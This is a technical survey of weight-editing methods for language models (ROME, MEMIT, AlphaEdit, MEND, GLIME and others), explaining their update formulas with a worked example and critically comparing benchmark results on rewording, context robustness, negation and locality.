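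Two lists of numbers describe the whole change, one for $r$ and one for $C^{-1}k$ divided by the denominator. Mathematicians call such a change rank-one, which gives the method its name. The change is still much less local than a one-line patch, because each entry of the matrix changes by the product of one number from each list. Correcting Millikan's profession can therefore slightly alter nearly every weight in the matrix.

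### How far an edit spreads

The update also determines what happens to every other key. Multiplying $W'$ by some other key $k'$ gives

$$W'k' = Wk' + r \cdot \frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k'}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

The layer's output for $k'$ moves in the direction of $r$, and the fraction determines how far. We call this fraction the spread. The edited key has a spread of 1 and gets the full correction, a key with a spread of 0.5 gets half, and a key with a spread of 0 gets none.

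Real keys have thousands of entries, but the keys in this example have two. The edited key is $k = (1, 0)$ and the other key is $k' = (0.8, 0.6)$. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix, which means the stored keys have no dominant direction. The top of the fraction is then $1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.6 = 0.8$ and the bottom is 1, so the spread is 0.8.

Now suppose that stored keys tend to have both entries large at once:

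$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 \\ -1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The denominator is now 2/3 and the numerator is $0.8 \times 2/3 - 0.6 \times 1/3 = 1/3$, so the spread falls to 0.5. For $k' = (1, 2)$, the numerator is $2/3 - 2/3 = 0$, so the edit has no effect on that key.

| Key | Spread when $C$ is the identity | Spread when stored keys favour large pairs |
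|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.5 |

With the identity matrix, the update adds $r$ to the first column of $W$ and leaves the second column unchanged. With the other $C$, it also subtracts half of $r$ from the second column, which partly cancels the change for keys with two large entries. Those keys are common, so the total squared disturbance falls by a quarter. However, the output for the rare key (0, 1), which the first update didn't change, now moves half as far as the output for the edited key, in the opposite direction.

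The formula gives the same result whether $(0.8, 0.6)$ comes from a rewording or from a prompt about a different person. If it comes from "The science to which Robert Millikan devoted himself was", a spread of 0.5 may be too small to bring out the new answer. If it comes from a prompt about Edwin Hubble, the same 0.5 shifts the model's answer about an astronomer towards physics. Generalization and specificity both depend on this ratio, and ROME can do well on both only if the keys for rewordings lie closer to $k$ than the keys for neighbouring subjects do, with closeness measured through $C^{-1}$. For this reason, Meng and colleagues filled CounterFact's specificity test with subjects that the model is likely to represent similarly.

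The formula is exact for the edited layer's output, but the model's answer also depends on later layers. Those layers are non-linear, so a spread of 0.5 won't necessarily move the probability of "physics" halfway. One prompt might switch to the new answer at 0.3 and another only at 0.9.

### MEMIT: many edits at once

A company that wants to update a model's facts would have thousands of corrections to make. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT for this purpose. It drops the requirement that the layer return each new value exactly and instead adds up the squared errors on old and new keys, looking for the matrix that makes the total smallest. This is a form of regularized least squares, and its solution is

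$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^{\top}]$$

$\Delta$ is the change to the weights, $K_1$ holds the keys of all the new facts, $R$ holds their residuals, and $\mathbb{E}[kk^{\top}]$ is the average the researchers estimate from sample text. $\lambda$ sets how much the old keys count. It is usually 15,000, as if the layer already stored 15,000 average keys and each new fact added one more.

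For a single edit in a single layer, this formula gives ROME's update multiplied by a number below 1. With the second $C$ from the example as $C_0$, the factor is 0.4, so the edited key gets 40 percent of its correction and the neighbour $(0.8, 0.6)$ gets 20 percent. The edit changes the neighbour less than ROME's does only because the whole update is scaled down.

MEMIT also divides the work among several layers, since earlier research had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8:

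1. It uses gradient descent to find, for each fact, a hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer.
2. It changes layer 3 so as to close about one sixth of the gap between the present hidden state and that target.
3. It runs the model again, because the change to layer 3 has altered the keys in the layers above, and has layer 4 close a fifth of the gap that remains.
4. It continues upward in the same way until layer 8 takes on all that is left.

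Least squares has no equivalent of a merge conflict, so it would average two conflicting answers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore removed any requests that gave different answers for the same subject and relation. Their filter keeps corrections to two different facts about one person, such as Millikan's field and his birthplace. MEMIT, like ROME, computes keys from the subject alone, so these two requests have the same key in the first layer it edits, but different target values.

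In a test of 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 percent on efficacy, 88.6 percent on generalization and 73.7 percent on specificity, compared with 83.5 percent on specificity for the unedited model. The whole batch took about seven and a half hours. Applying ROME 10,000 times, one edit after another, brought all three measures to about 50 percent. With only a few edits, ROME generalized better than MEMIT but had slightly lower specificity. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues think this is probably because ROME has to match each new value exactly. The factor of 0.4 in the example is consistent with this, since a weaker push affects both rewordings and neighbours less.

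### AlphaEdit: writing in unused directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, object that MEMIT has to compromise between preserving old facts and adding new ones, and that earlier researchers had favoured the new. Their method is meant to avoid this compromise. If the stored keys leave some directions unused, a weight change that responds only to those directions cannot affect the layer's output for the stored keys.

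If every stored key is a multiple of $(1, 1)$, the direction $(1, -1)$ is unused. AlphaEdit multiplies the weight change by a projection matrix $P$, which keeps the part of a key that lies in unused directions and removes the rest. Projecting $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$. To change the output for $(1, 0)$ by exactly $r$, an edit confined to this direction adds $r$ to the first column of $W$ and subtracts $r$ from the second. The edit therefore changes any key's output by $r$ times the key's first entry minus its second. This change is 0 for every multiple of $(1, 1)$ and $0.2r$ for $(0.8, 0.6)$.

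In a real model, Fang and colleagues collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and split $K_0K_0^{\top}$ into separate directions, each with a number, its eigenvalue, that measures how much of the stored keys lies along it. They build $P$ from the directions whose eigenvalue is close to zero. The full update is

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1}$$

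$K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method is also meant to protect, and the identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large changes. $P$ does not depend on the new facts, so researchers compute it once and reuse it. Fang and colleagues say the projection takes one additional line of code.

Fang and colleagues prove that the edited layer returns exactly what it did before for every key in $K_0$. The proof assumes eigenvalues of exactly zero, which are rare in practice. With 100,000 sampled keys and only a few thousand entries in each, the keys will usually have some component in every direction, leaving no direction free for the edit. They therefore treat any eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero, which makes the protection approximate. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured the disturbance of stored knowledge in Meta's LLaMA3-8B and found that it was above zero, grew as edits accumulated, and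 was often larger than under MEMIT.

The projection's contribution is also uncertain. *FisherEdit* (2026) separates three possible reasons why AlphaEdit preserves old knowledge: the projection, the strength of the penalty on large changes, and the threshold for calling a direction unused. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) points out that the unused space is finite and that researchers compute it from one fixed sample of facts.

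The protection can also weaken the edit. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that the projection shrinks the update, most of all when the key for the new fact lies largely in directions that stored keys already use. If the edited key in the example were $(1, 0.9)$, which is almost a multiple of $(1, 1)$, hitting the new value exactly would mean adding ten times $r$ to one column and subtracting ten times $r$ from the other. The output for $(1, 0)$ would then move by ten times the intended correction. AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes prevents this, but the edit then achieves only about 0.5 percent of its correction. The two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, since a real layer has far more dimensions, but a common kind of subject whose key resembles many others should still be harder to edit this way.

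### One objective with two coefficients

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are closely related. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) showed that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective, which combines preserving old keys with memorizing new ones. ROME requires the edited weights to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows an approximation. The same paper introduced EMMET, which makes many edits at once under ROME's exact requirement, and found that it performed about as well as MEMIT. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) sets out the objectives of ROME, MEMIT and EMMET side by side.

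Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, extended the family to AlphaEdit by giving each part its own coefficient:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = \lambda_1\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \lambda_2\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

$$\Delta = \lambda_1 RK_1^{\top}\,(\lambda_1K_1K_1^{\top} + \lambda_2K_0K_0^{\top})^{-1}$$

$V_1$ holds the values the edits call for, and $V_0$ holds the values the layer already returns for the old keys. With ordinary values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, this is MEMIT's rule for one layer. As $\lambda_1$ goes to infinity, the error allowed on new facts shrinks to zero, and the formula becomes ROME's for one edit or EMMET's for many. As $\lambda_2$ goes to infinity, the disturbance allowed to old keys shrinks to zero, so the change has to stay in unused directions. Adding a small penalty on large changes then gives a rule very like AlphaEdit's.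 For finite values, only the ratio between the coefficients matters, so Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) can write the common objective with a single $\lambda$ in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*

The earlier example shows what the coefficients do. Take $C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ for the old keys, $(1, 0)$ as the edited key and $(0.8, 0.6)$ as the other one:

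| $\lambda_1$ relative to $\lambda_2$ | Share of the correction at (1, 0) | Share at (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Equal | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 times | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 100 times | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited (ROME) | 1 | 0.50 |

The other key always gets half of what the edited key gets. For a single edit, the coefficients control the strength of the push, while the geometry of the stored keys controls how it divides between the edited key and others. AlphaEdit changes the geometry. $C^{-1}$ gives each direction more weight the less the stored keys use it, whereas $P$ gives full weight to directions below the threshold and none to the others. For one AlphaEdit edit, the other key's share relative to the edited key's is

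$$\frac{k^{\top}Pk'}{k^{\top}Pk}$$

This is the spread formula with $P$ in place of $C^{-1}$. AlphaEdit may protect stored keys better than ROME, but it uses no more information about which nearby keys belong to rewordings.

### Editors that learn to predict the change

KE and MEND, the two editors that made the model describe Millikan as a medical scientist in the Pierre Curie example, each train a second network, called a hypernetwork, to predict the weight change instead of solving for it with a formula. Both start from the gradient, which gives the change to every weight that would make the new answer slightly more likely. Applying the gradient directly would be ordinary fine-tuning. MEND splits the gradient of a weight matrix into pairs of vectors and trains the hypernetwork to transform those, which takes much less computation than predicting a whole matrix. In GPT models, MEND changes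 several of the last few layers.

A trained hypernetwork makes an edit in about a tenth of a second, compared with two seconds for ROME, but training it takes hours or days. How it edits also depends on its training examples. When Meng and colleagues trained a version of MEND on CounterFact edits, its generalization in GPT-2 XL rose from 65.4 to 97.0 percent, but its specificity fell from 37.9 to 5.5 percent because it had learned to apply each edit to neighbouring subjects as well as to rewordings.

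### The original results

zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, is a set of factual questions with true answers. A typical record asks for the year in which the Panzer 58 was commissioned (1958), rewords the question once, and adds an unrelated question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off. On 10,000 such records in GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the share of correct answers from 22.2 to 99.8 percent, and accuracy on the unrelated questions stayed at 24.2 percent. Plain fine-tuning was almost as good, with 99.6 and 23.2 percent. On reworded questions, ROME fell short of the versions of KE and MEND that the researchers had trained on zsRE itself.

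CounterFact, which uses false answers as the new facts, shows the differences between the methods more clearly. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two rewordings and ten prompts about other subjects that Wikidata places in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. Other prompts test the edit indirectly, for instance by having the model describe the restaurants around the university's headquarters.

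The main test covered 7,500 records in GPT-2 XL, with one fact changed at a time:

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only editor in the comparison that neither failed on many rewordings nor damaged many neighbours. In GPT-J it scored 99.9 percent on the prompt used for the edit, 99.1 percent on rewordings and 78.9 percent on neighbours. These percentages don't measure how far apart the two answers are. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer led the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the prompt used for the edit but by 62.7 points on rewordings, as one would expect if rewordings receive a weaker push. On neighbours, the correct answer's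 lead shrank only from 5.0 to 4.2 points.

Results were similar for longer passages of text. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL credited him with inventing the first vaccine. It called the physicist Robert Millikan an astronomer, as it had before the edit. For 50 inserted facts, fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME with text from models edited with constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

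Meng and colleagues took these results as support for their account of the middle feed-forward layers. They presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and cautioned that it was not a practical way to maintain a model.

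## Does an edit hold when the question is asked differently?

Once `days_to_seconds` is patched, every caller gets the corrected number, but a language model has no single function that handles every question about Robert Millikan. ROME scored 96.4 percent on reworded prompts, which suggests that the keys for most wordings are close enough to the edited key for the edit to apply. That score may overstate how well edits hold, because the prompts were short statements for the model to complete and CounterFact's scoring is lenient.

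### Answering without help

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether editors can correct the mistakes models make in ordinary question answering. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three widely used question sets, and they edited only answers the model had got wrong. For example, one edit supplies "Horacio Coppola" as the answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" After single edits by six editors, Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat answered 38.5 percent of the questions correctly on average. Such editors score about 96 percent under the usual tests.

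Scores varied widely between methods. A form of fine-tuning reached 61.1 percent, ROME 58.5, MEMIT 55.2 and MEND 33.3. WISE and GRACE, which store new knowledge in added components and leave the original weights unchanged, reached 21.6 and 1.2 percent. Without these two, the average is 52 percent.

Most of the gap comes from how researchers score the answers, since the new questions are only slightly harder than the old ones. When Yang and colleagues applied their stricter test to the older benchmarks, average success across three models fell from 95.6 to 43.8 percent on zsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 percent on CounterFact.

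One cause is teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct earlier words of the answer while scoring the next one. Suppose the question is "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" and the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with each name treated as one token. If the edited model's first word is "Albert", a user will probably see "Albert Einstein". Under teacher forcing, the tester marks "Albert" wrong, replaces it with "Wilhelm" and asks for the next word. "Conrad" is now an easy guess, and "Röntgen" is even easier. The model scores two out of three for an answer it would not have given. The tester also stops after three words, the length of the correct answer, and so doesn't see what the model would have written next.

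*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much teacher forcing raises scores. On 1,000 zsRE questions, an unedited Llama-3 model scored 45.7 percent with teacher forcing and 18.1 percent without it. Teacher forcing also cut scoring time from 1.82 minutes to 0.05 minutes, which may explain its popularity.

Yang and colleagues separated the causes by changing the test one step at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and the 8-billion-weight Llama-3. Each row in the table below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

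| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test, with teacher forcing | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Another model judges the whole answer, instead of a count of matching tokens | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| The model decides where to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

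The last change lowered the scores most. When nothing cut off their output, edited models often gave the right answer and kept writing. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The second answer is wrong, but the first still names the prize winner. So 55.6 percent probably understates how often ROME changed the fact, although a company could hardly release a model that writes like this.

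Rewording the questions lowered success less than switching to the stricter test did. Across all editors and models, success under the stricter test averaged 38.9 percent on the original QAEdit questions and 35.1 percent on rewordings. ROME's success in Llama-2 fell more than most, from 58.5 to 41.1 percent. These figures are for one edit at a time, and the same editors did far worse once edits accumulated.

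The scoring rule can change which editor looks best. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, compared MEMIT with three alternatives on CounterFact, making 16 edits at once in GPT-J. MEMIT came first, with 86.6 percent, when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, but last, with 31.2 percent, when each token of the answer had to be the most probable. Two of the alternatives, which put the new facts in the prompt and changed no weights, beat MEMIT when the test was whether the generated text contained the answer.

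Searching the generated text for the expected answer can produce false matches. When the prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", one model wrote about the Italian Parliament and then mentioned that he was born in Rome. The expected answer was "Rome", so the search counted this as a success. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand and found that longer outputs produced more of these false matches.

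### Text placed before the question

In a conversation, other text usually comes before the question. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called CHED to test whether such text makes an edited model give the old answer again. They took 21,782 CounterFact edits and used the database Wikidata to find words linked to the subject, the old answer or the new answer. They favoured rare words closely tied to the fact, and had GPT-4o mini write a sentence of at most 20 words using each one.

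One edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. To test this edit, CHED might put "He started playing basketball in high school, impressing everyone with his talent" before the prompt, or a sentence that names neither Jordan nor basketball but is about FIBA, the international basketball federation. An edit passes only if the next 50 tokens contain the new answer and not the old one.

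After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the results were:

| Sentence before the prompt | New answer given |
|---|---|
| None | 90.9% |
| Names the subject | 86.4% |
| Names the old answer | 46.4% |
| Names the new answer | 93.6% |
| Has a word related to the subject | 82.2% |
| Has a word related to the old answer | 72.7% |
| Has a word related to the new answer | 88.0% |

The drop to 46.4 percent is hard to interpret because a sentence saying that Jordan started out in basketball is evidence for the old answer, and a model's answer should depend partly on the preceding text. A preceding sentence can also change the answers of unedited models. The unedited Llama-3 gave the false new answer 1.3 percent of the time with no sentence before the prompt, and 40.1 percent of the time after a sentence that named that answer.

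The drop to 72.7 percent is better evidence of a weak edit, because a remark about FIBA does not contradict the claim that Jordan plays soccer. To check that the related word was responsible, Park and colleagues replaced it with a random one. When the user supplied the sentence in a chat, MEMIT's edits held 73.9 percent of the time if it contained a word related to the old answer and 85.2 percent if it contained a random word. This test examined only ten tokens of output, so its percentages don't match those in the table.

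Putting the related word before the prompt without a sentence around it was about as disruptive. Park and colleagues also found that the last position in the prompt often attended more to this word than to any other in the added text. This fits the earlier finding that attention heads can link a subject to an answer without the feed-forward weights that MEMIT changes. The edit strengthens the new answer, but "FIBA" also raises the probability of "basketball" through parts of the model that the edit didn't change.

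EMMET's edits were more resistant. The edited Llama-3 gave the new answer 78.0 percent of the time, even after a sentence naming the old one. But the same edits reduced its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 66.9 to 15.1 percent. An edit can apparently be strong enough to override the context but also severely damage the model.

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) uses the term "superficial editing" for when an edited model passes the usual tests but reverts to its old answer when given a prompt designed to elicit it. Several editing methods produced models that scored near-perfectly on conventional measures but still had severe problems of this kind. The paper looks for the cause in attention, the feed-forward layers and the residual stream (the running hidden state that every layer adds to). It also studies the same failure in attempts to make a model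 forget something.

### Choosing the new answer from a list

In the tests so far, the model had to produce the new answer. Gu and colleagues had it choose between the new answer and the old one. For example, an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave "Aubert" as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit changed this to "John Russell Hind". They then gave the edited model a question with "Aubert" as option A and "John Russell Hind" as option B. Gu and colleagues call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer unaided but does not choose it from the list.

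AlphaEdit was compared with two editors from outside the locate-and-edit family. RLEdit is trained by reinforcement learning to predict weight changes, while UltraEdit computes them without training and doesn't need a named subject. Each editor made 1,000 edits.

| Editor | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
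| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

RLEdit changed the model's free-form answers almost as often as AlphaEdit did, but it barely changed which answers the model picked from a list. When the RLEdit model answered freely, the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as probable as the old one, yet the model still picked the old answer from the list on most questions.

An edit aimed at particular words can produce this result. The edit makes the tokens "John Russell Hind" more likely after a question about 14 Irene. To choose from a list, the model must output the letter B, which the edit does not make more likely. The model has to match the name beside B to the question, so the edit must also affect how it compares answers.

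AlphaEdit passed this test, so surface compliance is not a general property of weight editing. The reason it did better is unclear. AlphaEdit changed the second matrix of layers 4 to 8, while the other two methods changed different matrices in layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24, and all three compute their changes differently. However, the model's scores on general benchmarks fell as AlphaEdit's edits accumulated.

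AlphaEdit's edits also rarely held when the prompt contradicted them. When Gu and colleagues added a passage supporting the old answer, the edited model chose the new answer only 5.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.0 percent for the unedited model. The prompt told the model to use the information provided, so this partly measures how well it follows instructions. But one would expect a model trained on 1,000 corrections to choose the new answer at least as often as a model without them.

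### "Is not" and "true or false"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that the apparent success of model editing is largely an illusion. In their main example, an edit makes a model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", although Darrieux was a French actress. The edited model also tends to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

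This test covered nine editors: MEMIT, AlphaEdit, EMMET, PMET, RECT, PRUNE, AdaEdit, NAMET and MEMIT-LTI. Each editor made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, on each of four datasets. The edits used either the ordinary sentence or its negation, and each version was tested with both kinds of prompt. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer after MEMIT edits. MQuAKE is a dataset built for multi-step questions, and WikiCounterFact is another set of false facts.

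| Sentence used for the edit | Test prompt ends in | CounterFact | zsRE | MQuAKE | WikiCounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "... is English" | "is" | 98.2% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| "... is English" | "is not" | 69.4% | 87.0% | 60.0% | 6.2% |
| "... is not English" | "is not" | 97.8% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 73.7% |
| "... is not English" | "is" | 81.5% | 83.5% | 79.0% | 43.6% |

In the second and fourth rows, a correctly edited model should almost never give the new answer. The other eight editors produced similar patterns. After an ordinary edit, "is not" led to the new answer 67 to 77 percent of the time on CounterFact, 83 to 89 percent on zsRE and 52 to 65 percent on MQuAKE, but only 4 to 8 percent on WikiCounterFact. Liu and colleagues' WikiCounterFact figures contradict their claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets.

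The way the edit is made helps explain the fourth row. To edit with "is not English", the editor searches for a value that makes "English" likely after "is not". Because the key comes from the name alone, the edited layer returns the same value for both prompts. The editor receives only a prompt and a word to produce after it, without the information that English is the wrong answer.

For the second test, Liu and colleagues asked models to judge whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false. The new answer is now in the question, and the model only has to say "true". The ranges cover all nine editors:

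| Dataset | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 46.1–76.5% | 27.0–37.3% |
| zsRE | 60.0–70.9% | 45.6–55.4% |
| WikiCounterFact | 45.8–65.8% | 12.9–18.8% |
| MQuAKE | 16.3–34.2% | 11.9–74.1% |

On CounterFact, the same editors had produced the new answer directly 95.6 to 98.4 percent of the time in Llama-3 and 65.0 to 93.5 percent in Qwen.

The scoring makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model classified as true both before and after the edit. Suppose an unedited model classifies 40 of 100 statements as true, and the edited model classifies those and 30 more as true. The edited model classifies 70 statements correctly, but its score is 30 out of 60, or 50 percent. The score is a reasonable measure of what the edits changed, but it is not directly comparable with a success rate that counts every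 case.

The test also contains no statements whose correct answer is "false", so a model that always outputs "true" would score very well. This may explain EMMET's 74.1 percent in the table. Every other editor scored below 17 percent on that dataset in Qwen, and EMMET produced the new answer directly in only 38.2 percent of cases.

### Is an edit only a shortcut?

Liu and colleagues explain these failures by comparing editing to an adversarial attack, in which someone adds faint noise to a photograph of a panda so that an image classifier labels it a gibbon. Both procedures search for a small change that forces a chosen output, and the easiest such change may have little to do with meaning. The editing objective specifies when the model should say "English" but not when it shouldn't. Liu and colleagues conclude that precise editing conflicts with a full understanding of the new fact.

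The negation results support this only weakly because they lack a baseline. Liu and colleagues did not report how often the unedited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If it does so about 70 percent of the time, the model was already bad at handling "not", and the edit only replaced "French" with "English", as intended. If the unedited model almost never makes this mistake, the edit caused it.

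Some evidence supports the first explanation. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that unedited models often misjudge negated text, treating accurate statements as if they contained invented information. That task differs from sentence completion, so it doesn't supply the missing baseline. The model and the editors were the same for WikiCounterFact, so its low figures also suggest that much depends on the facts and the phrasing.

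The true-or-false and multiple-choice results are stronger evidence because neither test involves negation and both account for the unedited model's answers. They show that many edits change the text a model generates without changing how it evaluates the same claim. But the effect varies too much to be an unavoidable result of editing. On the true-or-false test for CounterFact, AlphaEdit scored 76.5 percent with Llama-3 and 31.2 percent with Qwen. If the edits had changed only the wording of Llama-3's answers, the model should not have labeled three-quarters of the new statements as true. If they had fully changed the facts in Qwen, its score should have been far higher.

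The search for a new value optimizes for one string of words after one prompt. The results suggest that transfer to other kinds of question is a by-product that depends on the model and the editing method. The edit is like a patch written to make one test pass, and whether other callers get the right result is partly luck.

### Editing for more than one wording

If the narrow search is the problem, a broader one should help. Park and colleagues tried this with an editor called CoRE, which is based on MEMIT. In place of MEMIT's bland openings, such as text beginning with "The" or "Because", CoRE uses openings built from the subject, the old answer and the new answer, which are much more likely to interfere. It also adds a penalty for hidden states that differ from one opening to another:

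$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\|h_i^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell}\|^2$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ after opening $i$, $L$ is the number of layers included, $D$ is the length of each hidden state, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is small when the edit has a similar effect whichever opening comes first.

When a word related to the old answer came before the question, CoRE raised the success rate of edits in Llama-3 from 72.7 to 83.1 percent. When a sentence naming the old answer came first, the rate rose from 46.4 to 55.4 percent. Specificity stayed at about 35 percent, so the gain did not come from disturbing other facts more. Most of the first improvement came from training on harder openings, and most of the second came from the penalty. Although CoRE had trained on openings containing the old answer,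 its edits still failed nearly half the time when one appeared in the test.

The later paper *SUIT* (2025) reports that its editor averages 93.7 percent across CHED's six kinds of context, compared with 91.0 for AlphaEdit and 74.5 for MEMIT. After a sentence naming the old answer, MEMIT scores 73.6 percent in *SUIT* but 46.4 percent in Park and colleagues' tests, so the percentages from the two papers are not comparable. AlphaEdit already achieves most of SUIT's improvement over MEMIT.

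Editing with negated sentences has achieved less so far. "The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models" used AlphaEdit to insert 1,000 negated facts and found that the model became slightly better at judging other negated text. This tested whether a skill spreads from 1,000 examples, which is a demanding test for an editor designed to change single facts. A more direct test of Liu and colleagues' argument would be to search for a value that makes "English" likely after "is" and unlikely after "is not". None of the nine editors they tested does this.

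Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, take a different approach with a method called GLIME. It adjusts the feed-forward weights in layers 4 to 8 by gradient descent, as fine-tuning would, with three additions:

1. Alongside each edit, the model practises preferring good responses to bad ones on unrelated prompts. This discourages it from learning a fixed reaction to the edited question.
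2. It repeats a few earlier edits so that it does not lose them.
3. It removes from each weight change the part that lies in directions earlier edits used. If $G$ is the gradient and the columns of $B$ are those directions, the method uses $G(I - BB^{\top})$ instead of $G$.

Jung and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using sentences to complete. After making all the edits, they tested the model on reworded questions without teacher forcing. On a corrected version of MQuAKE, GLIME answered 80.0 percent of the reworded questions correctly, compared with 51.4 percent for AlphaEdit. It also did better on multiple-choice questions (63.3 percent against 43.4). On zsRE, GLIME's lead on reworded questions was smaller (59.8 percent against 45.1), and it preserved fewer unrelated answers than AlphaEdit (13.3 percent against 18.7).

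GLIME loses a smaller share of its score than AlphaEdit when prompts are reworded, but the larger difference is that more of its edits still work after a long series of edits. On the original MQuAKE prompts, GLIME answered 83.0 percent correctly and AlphaEdit 60.4 percent. GLIME's score on rewordings was 96 percent of its score on the original prompts, while AlphaEdit's was 85 percent. On zsRE, the shares were 89 and 84 percent.

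## Does an edit leave unrelated knowledge alone?

Changing the constant in `days_to_seconds` cannot affect the function that sorts customer names, because that function never uses the constant. A weight edit, however, can affect unrelated knowledge. ROME and its successors change a matrix that the model uses for every prompt, and the spread formula shows that other keys can receive part of the correction. Researchers therefore have to test how much else an edit changed, and their results depend heavily on the test they choose.

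### Scoring the answers that should stay the same

On zsRE, researchers ask the edited model a question unrelated to the edit and compare its answer with the one stored in the dataset. For "Who played Desmond Doss' father in Hacksaw Ridge?", the stored answer is "Hugo Weaving". They usually use teacher forcing and report the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first. On CounterFact, they compare the probabilities of two answers. After the Millikan edit, a prompt about Edwin Hubble passes if "astronomy" is still more probable than "physics".

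In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu and colleagues find faults in both methods. Checking against a stored answer can indicate damage where there is none, because the unedited model may never have given that answer, or the edited model may give it in other words, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". The two-candidate comparison misses any change that does not favour the new answer. If the edited model now describes Hubble as a chemist, it still passes as long as it ranks "astronomy" above "physics". Both methods also give credit for words that are easy to guess from earlier in the answer, such as "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts".

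To see how often this matters, Liu and colleagues tested an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 specificity questions from each dataset. They used gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each response agreed with the stored answer.

| Questions | Share of sample | Exact match with stored answer | Usual specificity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, model agreed with dataset | 33% | 0.5% | 40.6% of tokens |
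| zsRE, model disagreed | 67% | 0.0% | 37.6% of tokens |
| CounterFact, model agreed | 51% | 35.7% | 97.6% of comparisons |
| CounterFact, model disagreed | 49% | 0.0% | 81.2% of comparisons |
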